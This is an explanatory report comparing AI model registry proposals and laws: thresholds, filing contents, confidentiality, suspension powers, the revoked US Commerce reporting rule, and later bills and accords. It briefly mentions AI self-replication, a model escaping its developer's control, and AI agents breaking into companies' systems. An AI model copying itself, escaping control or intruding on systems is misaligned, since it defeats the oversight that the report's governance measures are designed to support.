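# AI model registries compared: who must report, what they disclose, and who may see it

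## What an AI model registry is and what its designers must decide

An AI model registry is an official record of AI models, or of related systems, services and companies, that a government compiles from legally required filings. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a central database of the most capable models, with ordinary commercial details and safety-relevant information about each one. Governments keep similar records of many other things. Drivers register cars, pesticide makers register their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency, and chemical companies in the EU register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. AI registries are recent. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools after a mayoral order in 2019, and China announced a national registry in 2021.

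The research organisation Convergence Analysis (2024) warns that the term "model registry" has another meaning. Software developers also use it for a private database, with no legal role, in which they keep successive versions of their own models.

### What a government gets from one

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a rule that a person, company or product must be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in a jurisdiction. Registration gives the state "legibility", a word she takes from James Scott's work on how states came to see their subjects. For example, officials who wanted to tax land first needed maps showing each plot and who owed tax on it.

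According to Hadfield, regulators could understand older kinds of AI well enough without a registry. A program that classified tumours or scored loan applicants was part of a product or process from a business they already knew. Large general-purpose models are harder to understand from outside. People can build almost anything on them, nobody can reliably predict what a new one will be able to do, and companies develop the most advanced ones behind trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements. A safety regulator can buy a car and crash it, but outsiders have no equivalent test for a model whose training they can't inspect or afford to repeat.

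The most basic product of a registry is a list of what exists, and even a list of very thin entries has some use. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the registers of China and the UK and found that China's published entries, a few lines each, were enough to show how activity spreads across the industry: 76% of the registered organisations had filed only one algorithm. This is closer to market intelligence than to safety information, since it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

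A registry also gives the government someone to contact. When a company registers in the ordinary way, it names an agent to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or enforcement action. An AI registry can likewise provide a legal contact for a model, including one from abroad. McKernon and colleagues would also ask for emergency contact details.

A registry also makes it easier to add rules later, because a legislature can attach a new duty to a class of entries, such as all models above a certain size, without first having to find out who is in the class. McKernon and colleagues list audits, incident reporting, restrictions on access and licensing among the things a government could add. They insist that the registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but their list will probably not reassure people who worry about that. China's register is a precedent for this kind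 of growth. It first covered algorithms that recommend content, and regulators extended it to generative AI when that arrived.

### Registration, licensing and their neighbours

A licence is permission that a developer must get in advance from an official, who examines the application and may refuse it. Pure registration requires only information. Under the registry that Hadfield proposes, a developer would disclose what it knows about its model and face penalties for gaps or fraud, but would not have to pass a test or meet a standard. McKernon and colleagues leave licensing out because, in their view, the methods for testing AI models were too immature to support it. Licensing suits fields such as medicine, where regulators understand the risks and know what reduces them.

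How far a registry differs from a licence depends on what happens to a model that is missing from the list. If the law forbids its sale, registration is a condition of doing business. If officials can also suspend an entry, they can take a model off the market. Hadfield wants them to have this power. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered, so suspension would work as an "off-switch". Such a registry falls between a list and a licence, because it admits any developer that files properly but lets officials remove a model later.

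Some registers require approval before a system can operate, while others only record it. Pi and colleagues classify China's system as approval before market entry, because the authorities review the filing and a service without a filing number cannot lawfully operate. In the UK register, which covers the government's own tools, nobody reviews the entries, and a department that fails to file faces no formal consequence.

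Registering a model means describing it in its normal state. Reporting an incident, which means telling the authorities that something has gone wrong, is a separate duty, though the same statute often imposes both. The two work better together, since an investigator with a register can trace a harm to a specific model and its developer, but one office need not hold both. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register their procedures for reporting incidents, and accept that the reports themselves may go elsewhere.

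Developers also publish their own documentation, often as a "model card", which describes a model and how it performed in tests. Some do this voluntarily, and some laws now require it. Even when publication is required, the government may still have no list of models, because each document can appear only on its developer's website.

Real laws combine all of these. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model above a certain size to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. Only the notification is registration in the strict sense. Asking what each duty does is usually more informative than arguing over whether the whole law counts as a registry.

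### Training compute, and why legislators use it

The "certain size" in the EU's law, and in several others, is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 10,000 of these chips for a year.

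One can also work out the total from the design of the model. This takes two numbers: the parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets, and the tokens, the fragments of text or other data that the model trains on. For each token the model makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Hence the rule of thumb:

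training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold in California and New York law. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include both routes, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives examples of both. One model, with 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the rule of six gives. Another used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s and took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 490 trillion operations per second from each chip.

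There is some disagreement about which training compute to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it in further rounds. McKernon and colleagues want to count both, and a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests the same. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that refinement usually added around 1% to the total, and that re-measuring every refined version would be a lot of work for little benefit. Their figures date from 2024, and their position is harder to defend for a model whose later training uses a large share of the compute.

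Legislators want to know which models can do dangerous things, but nobody can measure that cheaply and early, so they use training compute as a stand-in. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities. Compute also has practical advantages over a test of capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold normally ends up with a weaker model.

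Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic. A compute threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms without naming them.

Still, compute is a rough guide to capability and an even rougher one to risk, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler conclude that it should serve as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Compute is therefore a better trigger for registration than for licensing. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, registering it wastes some of the developer's time, whereas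 refusing it a license on that basis would keep it off the market.

### Five decisions

Anyone who drafts a registry law must decide what gets an entry, where the duty to file begins, what goes into the filing, when it is due and who may read it.

The unit of registration, or what each entry covers, can be a developer, a model, a system built on a model (such as a program for ranking job applicants) or a service offered to users. A list of developers is short and shows officials whom to contact, but it doesn't show how many models each company has. A list of models requires a decision about what counts as one model. GPT-3, the OpenAI system from 2020, was a family of eight models, and McKernon and colleagues found that the count had since reached at least fifty. Separate entries for all of them would make a registry unmanageably long, while a single entry would group models that differ in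 size by a factor of a thousand. Modified models raise a similar problem. Under the EU's guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that alters another firm's model may take on a provider's duties if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hadfield and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would also register AI agents, which are programs that carry out transactions on their own for a user.

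A registry can set its threshold by compute, revenue, number of users, field of use, or a combination of these. Where to set it depends on the registry's purpose. In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors suggested a threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models past that point. They did not claim that danger started there. A legislator worried mainly about harm might choose a different threshold, perhaps a much lower one for models trained on biological data. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

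A filing may contain as little as a name and an address, or it may also cover training data, test results and security measures. McKernon and colleagues would mostly ask for information the developer already has, and only where it serves a stated purpose. A registry can instead require developers to produce something new, as China does with a security self-assessment whose template varies by type of algorithm. More detailed filings also mean more work for the government, and Pi and colleagues are unsure whether the Chinese authorities can verify everything they receive.

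Filing early gives officials longer to react but less information they can rely on, since a developer cannot report test results for a model it has not finished. It also produces paperwork about experiments that never reach users. McKernon and colleagues favour registration before public release, though they acknowledge that a model can do damage earlier, for example if it leaks or if its developer loses control of it during testing. A rule tied to public release also leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use. EU law sets an earlier deadline, requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the compute threshold or they expect it to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. For government algorithms, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites several organisations that support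 early filing because citizens can only take part in a decision if they hear of it before the system is running. Entries also go out of date, so the law must specify when developers update them.

A registry can be fully public, split between open and closed fields, or regulator-only, meaning that only named authorities can read the filings. Designers usually close part of a registry to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping someone who means harm. The UK publishes its whole record, China publishes six fields from a much longer filing, and Hadfield's proposed registry would keep developers' disclosures within government.

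The line between split and regulator-only access is not very sharp. If business customers must check that a model is registered, they need a way to look it up, so even the confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues propose has a public search page showing whether a model is listed. Designers must also decide the level of access and the registry's contents together. Developers will resist handing over technical details that their competitors could read, so a government that intends to publish everything should expect to ask for less or receive vaguer answers.

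## The proposal for a confidential national registry

The proposal for the registry that McKernon and colleagues describe began as a short commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) asked governments to make developers register the largest generative models with a secure government office. Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was then Carnegie's president, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. Hadfield worked out the details with McKernon, Glasser and Deric Cheng in the 2024 report, then restated the case in her 2026 article for the scientific journal PNAS.

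All three versions keep filings confidential and ban the use of any model that its developer should have registered but didn't. They differ in how much information a filing contains and on what grounds officials could remove a model from the registry.

### Where government knowledge stops

In 2023 policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their generative models. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the companies were not much better informed, since each knew its own models but could only guess about its rivals'. An office that received filings from all of them could compare their models. If one developer reported that its model had a dangerous ability, officials could ask whether similar models had it too, including those whose developers had never tested for it.

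This argument leads to an unusual threshold, one that depends on what the government knows. A law aimed at dangerous models has to specify where danger begins, and leading scientists disagree about that. Hadfield contrasts Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who believe AI threatens humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and finds the idea ridiculous. With this threshold, her registry could start work without settling the matter, and the filings would supply some of the evidence that the scientists lack.

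Taken strictly, though, the argument doesn't lead to a threshold just above GPT-4. OpenAI had not published that model's size or its training data, so officials were in the dark about models below the line as well. McKernon and colleagues give a more practical reason for a line above existing models, which is that it spares developers from filing retroactively. They also depart from Hadfield's reasoning in places. Their stated goal is a registry of all models that pose a potential risk of significant harm, and they would require registration of any model that meets one of these conditions:

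- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- its developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running;
- its developer used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has lowered the barrier to entry in one. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of an AI system to copy and improve itself.

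The first three conditions would have excluded every model released before 2024. The fourth, a danger threshold, is a thousand times lower than the first and could affect people far from the frontier. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which a university biology laboratory could afford.

The choice between the two rationales matters most when someone revises the threshold. An office that wants to track models it does not yet understand could raise the threshold as it became familiar with each generation, but an office that wants to prevent harm would have to lower it as algorithms improved. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after two and a half years at most. The researchers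 recommend continual revision but do not explain which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

Hadfield also wrote that the US had no registration regime specific to AI. She submitted her article on 1 February 2026, before New York amended its frontier model law in March. Large developers must now register with a state office by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Her statement is therefore out of date, although New York lists developers rather than models. It was also slightly too broad when she made it, since the 2024 report, which she co-wrote, had counted New York City's list of its agencies' algorithmic tools as the first significant model registry.

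### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues propose the longest filing of the three versions. A developer would submit it before release, then confirm or correct it twice a year. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates too burdensome and annual ones too slow to keep up with the field.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name and form, registration or tax number, address, emergency contact | Ownership, revenue and major clients, which are optional extras |
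| Model | Names of the model family and each version, release date, whether it is still on the market | |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | |
| Training compute | Total operations, including later refinement, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data | Sources and copyright status |
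| Design | General type, kinds and number of layers, notable departures from standard designs | Precise configurations |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, name of any cloud provider | Detailed information about physical facilities |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of the tests that the developer chose to run | Any test it did not run |
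| Uses | Plain description of main purposes and of other major uses found | |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response | |

The proposal is inconsistent about whether developers should disclose where their training data came from. The summary of the 2024 report includes this in the filing, but the detailed recommendation leaves it out because developers guard their sources and fear copyright lawsuits. Hadfield's 2026 article includes it again, though her list is otherwise much shorter: training compute, the quantity of data, the number of parameters, the tests the developer ran, and what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

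To keep the work manageable, McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models into a family and describe only the most capable version in full. A new version would need a complete filing if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, compute or training data. Smaller updates would need only a name. Every model in a family would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one, to discourage developers from abusing the rule by putting everything they make into one family. This incentive is sensible but weak for now, because the proposed registry attaches hardly any requirements to an entry.

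Registration would not require a licence or any tests, so a careless developer would have less to report than a careful one. An empty section on biological weapons would still be useful to know about, but an official could not tell from it whether the model was harmless or nobody had checked.

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry with little outsourcing, so that its staff learn enough to advise on future rules. They note that after a series of failures at Boeing, investigators blamed the company's role in certifying its own aircraft. Hadfield likewise hopes the registry's staff will form the core of any later regulator.

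Such an office may be hard to build. Cuéllar also co-wrote the more sceptical *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing would require a dedicated agency, could take years to establish and might fall hardest on developers with few resources. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to registration. The proposal's high general threshold addresses the concern about small developers reasonably well, except for those covered by the lower threshold for high-risk fields. It does not address the shortage of officials who can read a technical filing and spot problems in it.

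### Enforcement through buyers

Hadfield and her co-authors rely mainly on customers to enforce the duty to register. A developer that registers a model would receive a unique identifier, perhaps with a digital certificate like those that web browsers use to confirm that a site is genuine. A bank that wants to build a customer-service program on the model would look it up and could go ahead if it found an entry. If the law requires an entry and there is none, the bank would have to choose another model or risk a fine, which for a large company could be a substantial percentage of annual turnover. The developer could be fined as well, but McKernon and colleagues expect the loss of customers to be the main incentive to register.

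American employers already check that new staff are allowed to work in the country, often through a government system called E-Verify, and banks must verify their customers' identities. In both cases, the government makes thousands of private parties do checks that would otherwise need inspectors. The method also works on foreign developers, because a US agency can easily fine their American customers, even though it may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American office.

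The three texts differ on who has to check. In 2023 the duty covered companies, individuals and government bodies. A year later McKernon and colleagues conceded that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public money, and they expected the rule to work best between businesses. In 2026 Hadfield mentioned only commercial purchasers. Narrowing the duty was probably unavoidable, but it means that developers who serve consumers directly have less to fear from the rule than those who depend on corporate contracts.

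Similar schemes for AI agents also depend on trade. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents present credentials when they transact, and that businesses that fail to check them might share liability for any harm. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, anyone who checks registration would refuse computing power, payment or data to an unregistered agent that copies itself. The benefit grows with the share of agents that are registered, so a duty to register does more good if it starts before unregistered agents are common. Buyer checks on models are similarly limited, because they put pressure on developers only to the extent that developers need customers who check.

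### What the public would have to see

McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry confidential except for the search page that buyers need. They argue that confidentiality would protect trade secrets and hazardous information and make the registry quicker to set up. Hadfield compares the arrangement to tax, where the authorities may see a company's accounts even though nobody has decided that the public should see them. She does not object to separate laws that require developers to publish information.

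A search page that shows only registered models may not be enough, however, because the duty to check applies only to models above the threshold. When the bank finds no entry, it needs to know whether the developer has broken the law or the model is too small to register. That depends on training compute, data and parameters, which the registry keeps secret. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to reassure large clients by guaranteeing in their contracts that a model is registered or exempt. A bank can probably obtain that guarantee, but a small business buying a subscription online has little power to negotiate. The office could solve the problem by also listing models it has confirmed to be exempt, though that would extend its work to developers the threshold was meant to exclude.

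The search page would also reveal some information about the models listed, though none of it is very damaging. An entry would show that a model exceeds at least one threshold, which its developer may not have announced. Because developers file before release, the page could also expose unreleased products unless the office withheld entries until launch.

Hadfield wants a separate registry for AI agents to be public so that anyone harmed by an agent can find out whom to sue. The same argument would support publishing a legal contact for each model. McKernon and colleagues consider basic company information low-risk, but their exception to confidentiality covers only whether a particular developer has registered a particular model.

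### Suspending a registration

The 2023 proposal made removal from the register a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. By 2026, Hadfield was also proposing to let officials suspend a registration when they detect a serious enough risk, even if the developer has filed honestly.

A suspension halts the model only once customers learn of it. A bank that checked the registry only when it signed the contract would keep using the model. Hadfield therefore suggests that the customer's software might verify the registration continually, perhaps every time it sends a request to the model through an API, the interface that connects one program to another. Such a check could halt a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers) within minutes. It would also make every business that used the model dependent on the registry's computers. If those computers failed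 or were attacked, the software would have to either stop or continue without checking.

The power to suspend a model is hard to reconcile with the promise of a registry without standards. An official who halts a model because it is too dangerous is applying a standard, even if it is unwritten. Hadfield doesn't specify how serious the risk must be, who would decide, or how a developer could appeal. The power could also discourage testing. Developers must report what they know, and what they report can get their model suspended, so an unscrupulous company is safest if it avoids finding out about dangers. Penalties for incomplete filings wouldn't help, because a company that has run no tests has no results to conceal. Compulsory tests for the most serious dangers would remove much of this incentive, but they would also give up the light regulation that was supposed to make the registry acceptable.

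The US government can halt a hosted model without a registry, as events in June 2026 showed. The Miami Herald reported in *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. The order cited national security and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses should not let anything critical depend on a single model.

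The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A registry would have given the government little extra power in this case, since officials already knew whom to write to. A registry would matter more if a foreign developer ignored the letter, because American customers would still have to stop using the model. The law creating the registry could also have set out a procedure.

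American legislators have been considering such powers separately from any registry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block a model. The bill that CNA describes, which Anthropic has been circulating in Congress, is more specific about grounds and procedure than Hadfield's article. A federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Getting a judge's order is slower than changing a model's status in a database, but a company facing the overnight loss of its main product will want a judge to review the decision.

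### Downloaded models and internal use

Suspension is much weaker against open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can control such a model after release, because there is no single point at which to deny access. A suspension could still oblige cloud companies to stop offering the model to customers, but it could not switch off a copy on a company's own computers. The law could require the company to check the register regularly and delete the model if its status changed, but officials would have to verify that it had done so, and someone who downloaded the model to commit a crime would ignore the rule.

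People often retrain open-weight models and release them under new names, and a search for the new name wouldn't show that the original is suspended. Regulators would need rules on which altered copies a suspension covers, and a way to recognise those copies.

Hadfield says that whether a business should have to verify registration when it downloads an open-weight model for internal use depends on the risks. She considers this less urgent because, in her account, open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That was doubtful by the time she published. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. The rule of six gives roughly 3.9 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the usual outside estimates for GPT-4 but below the 10^26 threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggest. Whether their registry would have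 covered the largest open models of the time therefore depends on which version of the threshold a legislature adopted.

The best time to act on an open-weight model is before its release. The registry would receive a filing at that point, but it couldn't refuse permission, because registration is not a licence. An official alarmed by the filing would have to suspend the entry before the developer published the weights. None of the three texts sets a minimum time between filing and publication, so a developer could do both on the same day.

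A developer that uses its own unreleased model inside the company has no customer who could check the register, and under the 2024 rules it wouldn't have to file. McKernon and colleagues want governments to extend oversight to models in development eventually, but they judged that this would need far more government infrastructure than a registry tied to release. The bill Anthropic has been circulating appears to go further. It would bar every part of the government except the court from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which implies that the court could suspend all three.

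## US federal reporting to the Commerce Department, and its end

In October 2023, President Biden ordered something close to what Hadfield and her co-authors proposed that year. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. Commerce sent a first compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect, and Congress has passed nothing to replace it.

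### Who had to report

Section 4.2 of the order covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A developer may not know whether its model fits that description, so the order also set numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own:

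- more than 10^26 operations for a model of any kind;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with all the machines in one data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

Reaching the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 320,000 A100 chips. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real runs are slower. Owners had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had, even if they trained no models themselves. These reports would have shown officials where a very large model could be trained, but not whether anyone was training one.

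The order also told Commerce to propose separate regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a sufficiently large model. Without these regulations, many foreign developers would have gone unreported, because Commerce later limited its own reporting rule to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and individuals located in the country.

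### The quarterly cycle

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would have made this reporting a regular requirement.

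Every quarter, a company above either threshold would have emailed the Bureau a short notice listing its large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the six months after the notice's due date. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

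The rule would have required reports much earlier than the registration before release that McKernon and colleagues propose. A training run planned well ahead for September would have appeared in the April and July notices. The rule would also have covered models that a company never released. But a company that decided on a run in late July and started it in August could have waited until October to report it.

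The questions would cover training plans, the physical and digital security of the training process, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. The company would also report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model fail or do something dangerous. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports were to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. As in the McKernon proposal, a company would report only the tests it had run.

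The Bureau changed the thresholds for both models and clusters. It left biological models to a separate survey, so the quarterly rule had only the general threshold of 10^26. For clusters, it raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which would stop an owner from escaping the rule by spreading a fast cluster over several buildings.

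### A file that only the government could read

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Section 705(d) of the Act also limited who could read the reports, because it prohibits publishing or disclosing confidential information collected under the Act unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

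The Bureau promised this protection for everything filed under the rule, presumably including the notices themselves. The public would not even have had a list of the companies that reported. Without a search page or model identifiers, the bank in Hadfield's scheme could not have checked whether its supplier had filed, so enforcement would have depended on the government alone. In that respect, the federal system was less open than the confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues designed.

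It also left outsiders with little to judge the system by. Eight months after its survey, the Bureau publicly estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so the public could not tell from the estimate whether any did.

### Authority, burden and security

The use of a defence statute to monitor commercial products was the most obvious target for a legal challenge. The Bureau argued that manufacturers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and how well they would resist an attack. It added that the country had to prepare for hostile states or terrorists using such models.

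That argument is fairly strong for an occasional survey, since the Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base. It is less convincing for permanent supervision of every large training run, including those for products with no military customer. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said the reports would be vital for ensuring that models met stringent standards for safety and reliability, but the rule set no such standards and only required companies to answer questions. The revocation left the legal issue unresolved.

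The reporting burden looks small compared with the cost of training. The Bureau estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all companies together and gave no dollar figure. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year, while Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a single training run at the threshold costs about $70 million. The hours estimate is shaky because the Bureau would have written the detailed questions only after a company gave notice, and the rule let it ask about more than the listed topics. Companies with nothing new to report could say so, which would have saved them some work.

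Data security was a more serious problem. The government would be gathering in one place information that would be very useful to a thief, including where the largest clusters were and how each developer guarded its weights. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Section 705(d) limits what officials may disclose but does not protect the data from hackers.

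Some critics thought the rule required too little. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, Chaudhry (2024) called for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of companies' tests and safety practices. He also proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel through which employees could report information. The channel would have addressed a weakness in enforcement. The Act lets the government inspect company records and take sworn testimony, but officials need some reason to suspect that a report is incomplete before they know what to look for.

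The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and the Bureau did not finish it in the two months that remained. Agencies normally answer the main objections when they issue a final rule, so the Bureau never formally replied to them.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey without a new statute, provided Congress keeps the Act's powers to collect information in force. The Act's confidentiality rule should still protect the answers companies gave in 2024.

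One president created the reporting system by executive order, and another ended it the same way before quarterly reporting began. California, Illinois and New York now use the order's 10^26 threshold in their own laws. California's and Illinois's laws combine public reports with confidential summaries, and New York's adds a public list of registered developers.

### Voluntary arrangements since 2025

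Federal officials still see some models before release, but only if the developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not cover every leading developer or make the test results public.

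In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified testing process determines which models count as "covered frontier models", based on how well they can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. This criterion reflects a model's danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but it requires testing the model first, and the developer can decline to take part. The order gave the agencies until 1 August to define the covered models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the definition might be too narrow or the review too short, and that a federal store of sensitive information about models would attract attackers, which was also the difficulty with the Bureau's plan.

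After AI agents broke into several companies' systems that summer, the White House turned to self-policing. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board would read the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

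The companies have since agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. These checks might improve how the companies behave, but they don't replace the 2023 reports. The audits go to a company's own board, and the accord's four layers of control include no filing with the government. The accord also doesn't bind developers that never signed it.

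The government can still demand information from particular companies when it suspects wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI developers, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. Such an investigation can obtain more detail than a quarterly notice, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong.

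### Bills that would bring reporting back

The bill closest to a registry is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. The House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry of them. These developers would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual independent audit. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report when it released the model and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents.

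The access rules are roughly the reverse of Biden's. The list of developers and most of the documents would be public, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. Licensed private organisations would also assess whether the very largest developers' safety measures were adequate. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that these assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests once the government held them. The summary mentions no duty to report planned training runs or computing clusters. Officials would learn more about how companies manage risk but could learn of a particular model much later.

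The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts a developer as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in the same period. A well-funded laboratory with no product could therefore spend any amount without having to register. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the requirement to cover them.

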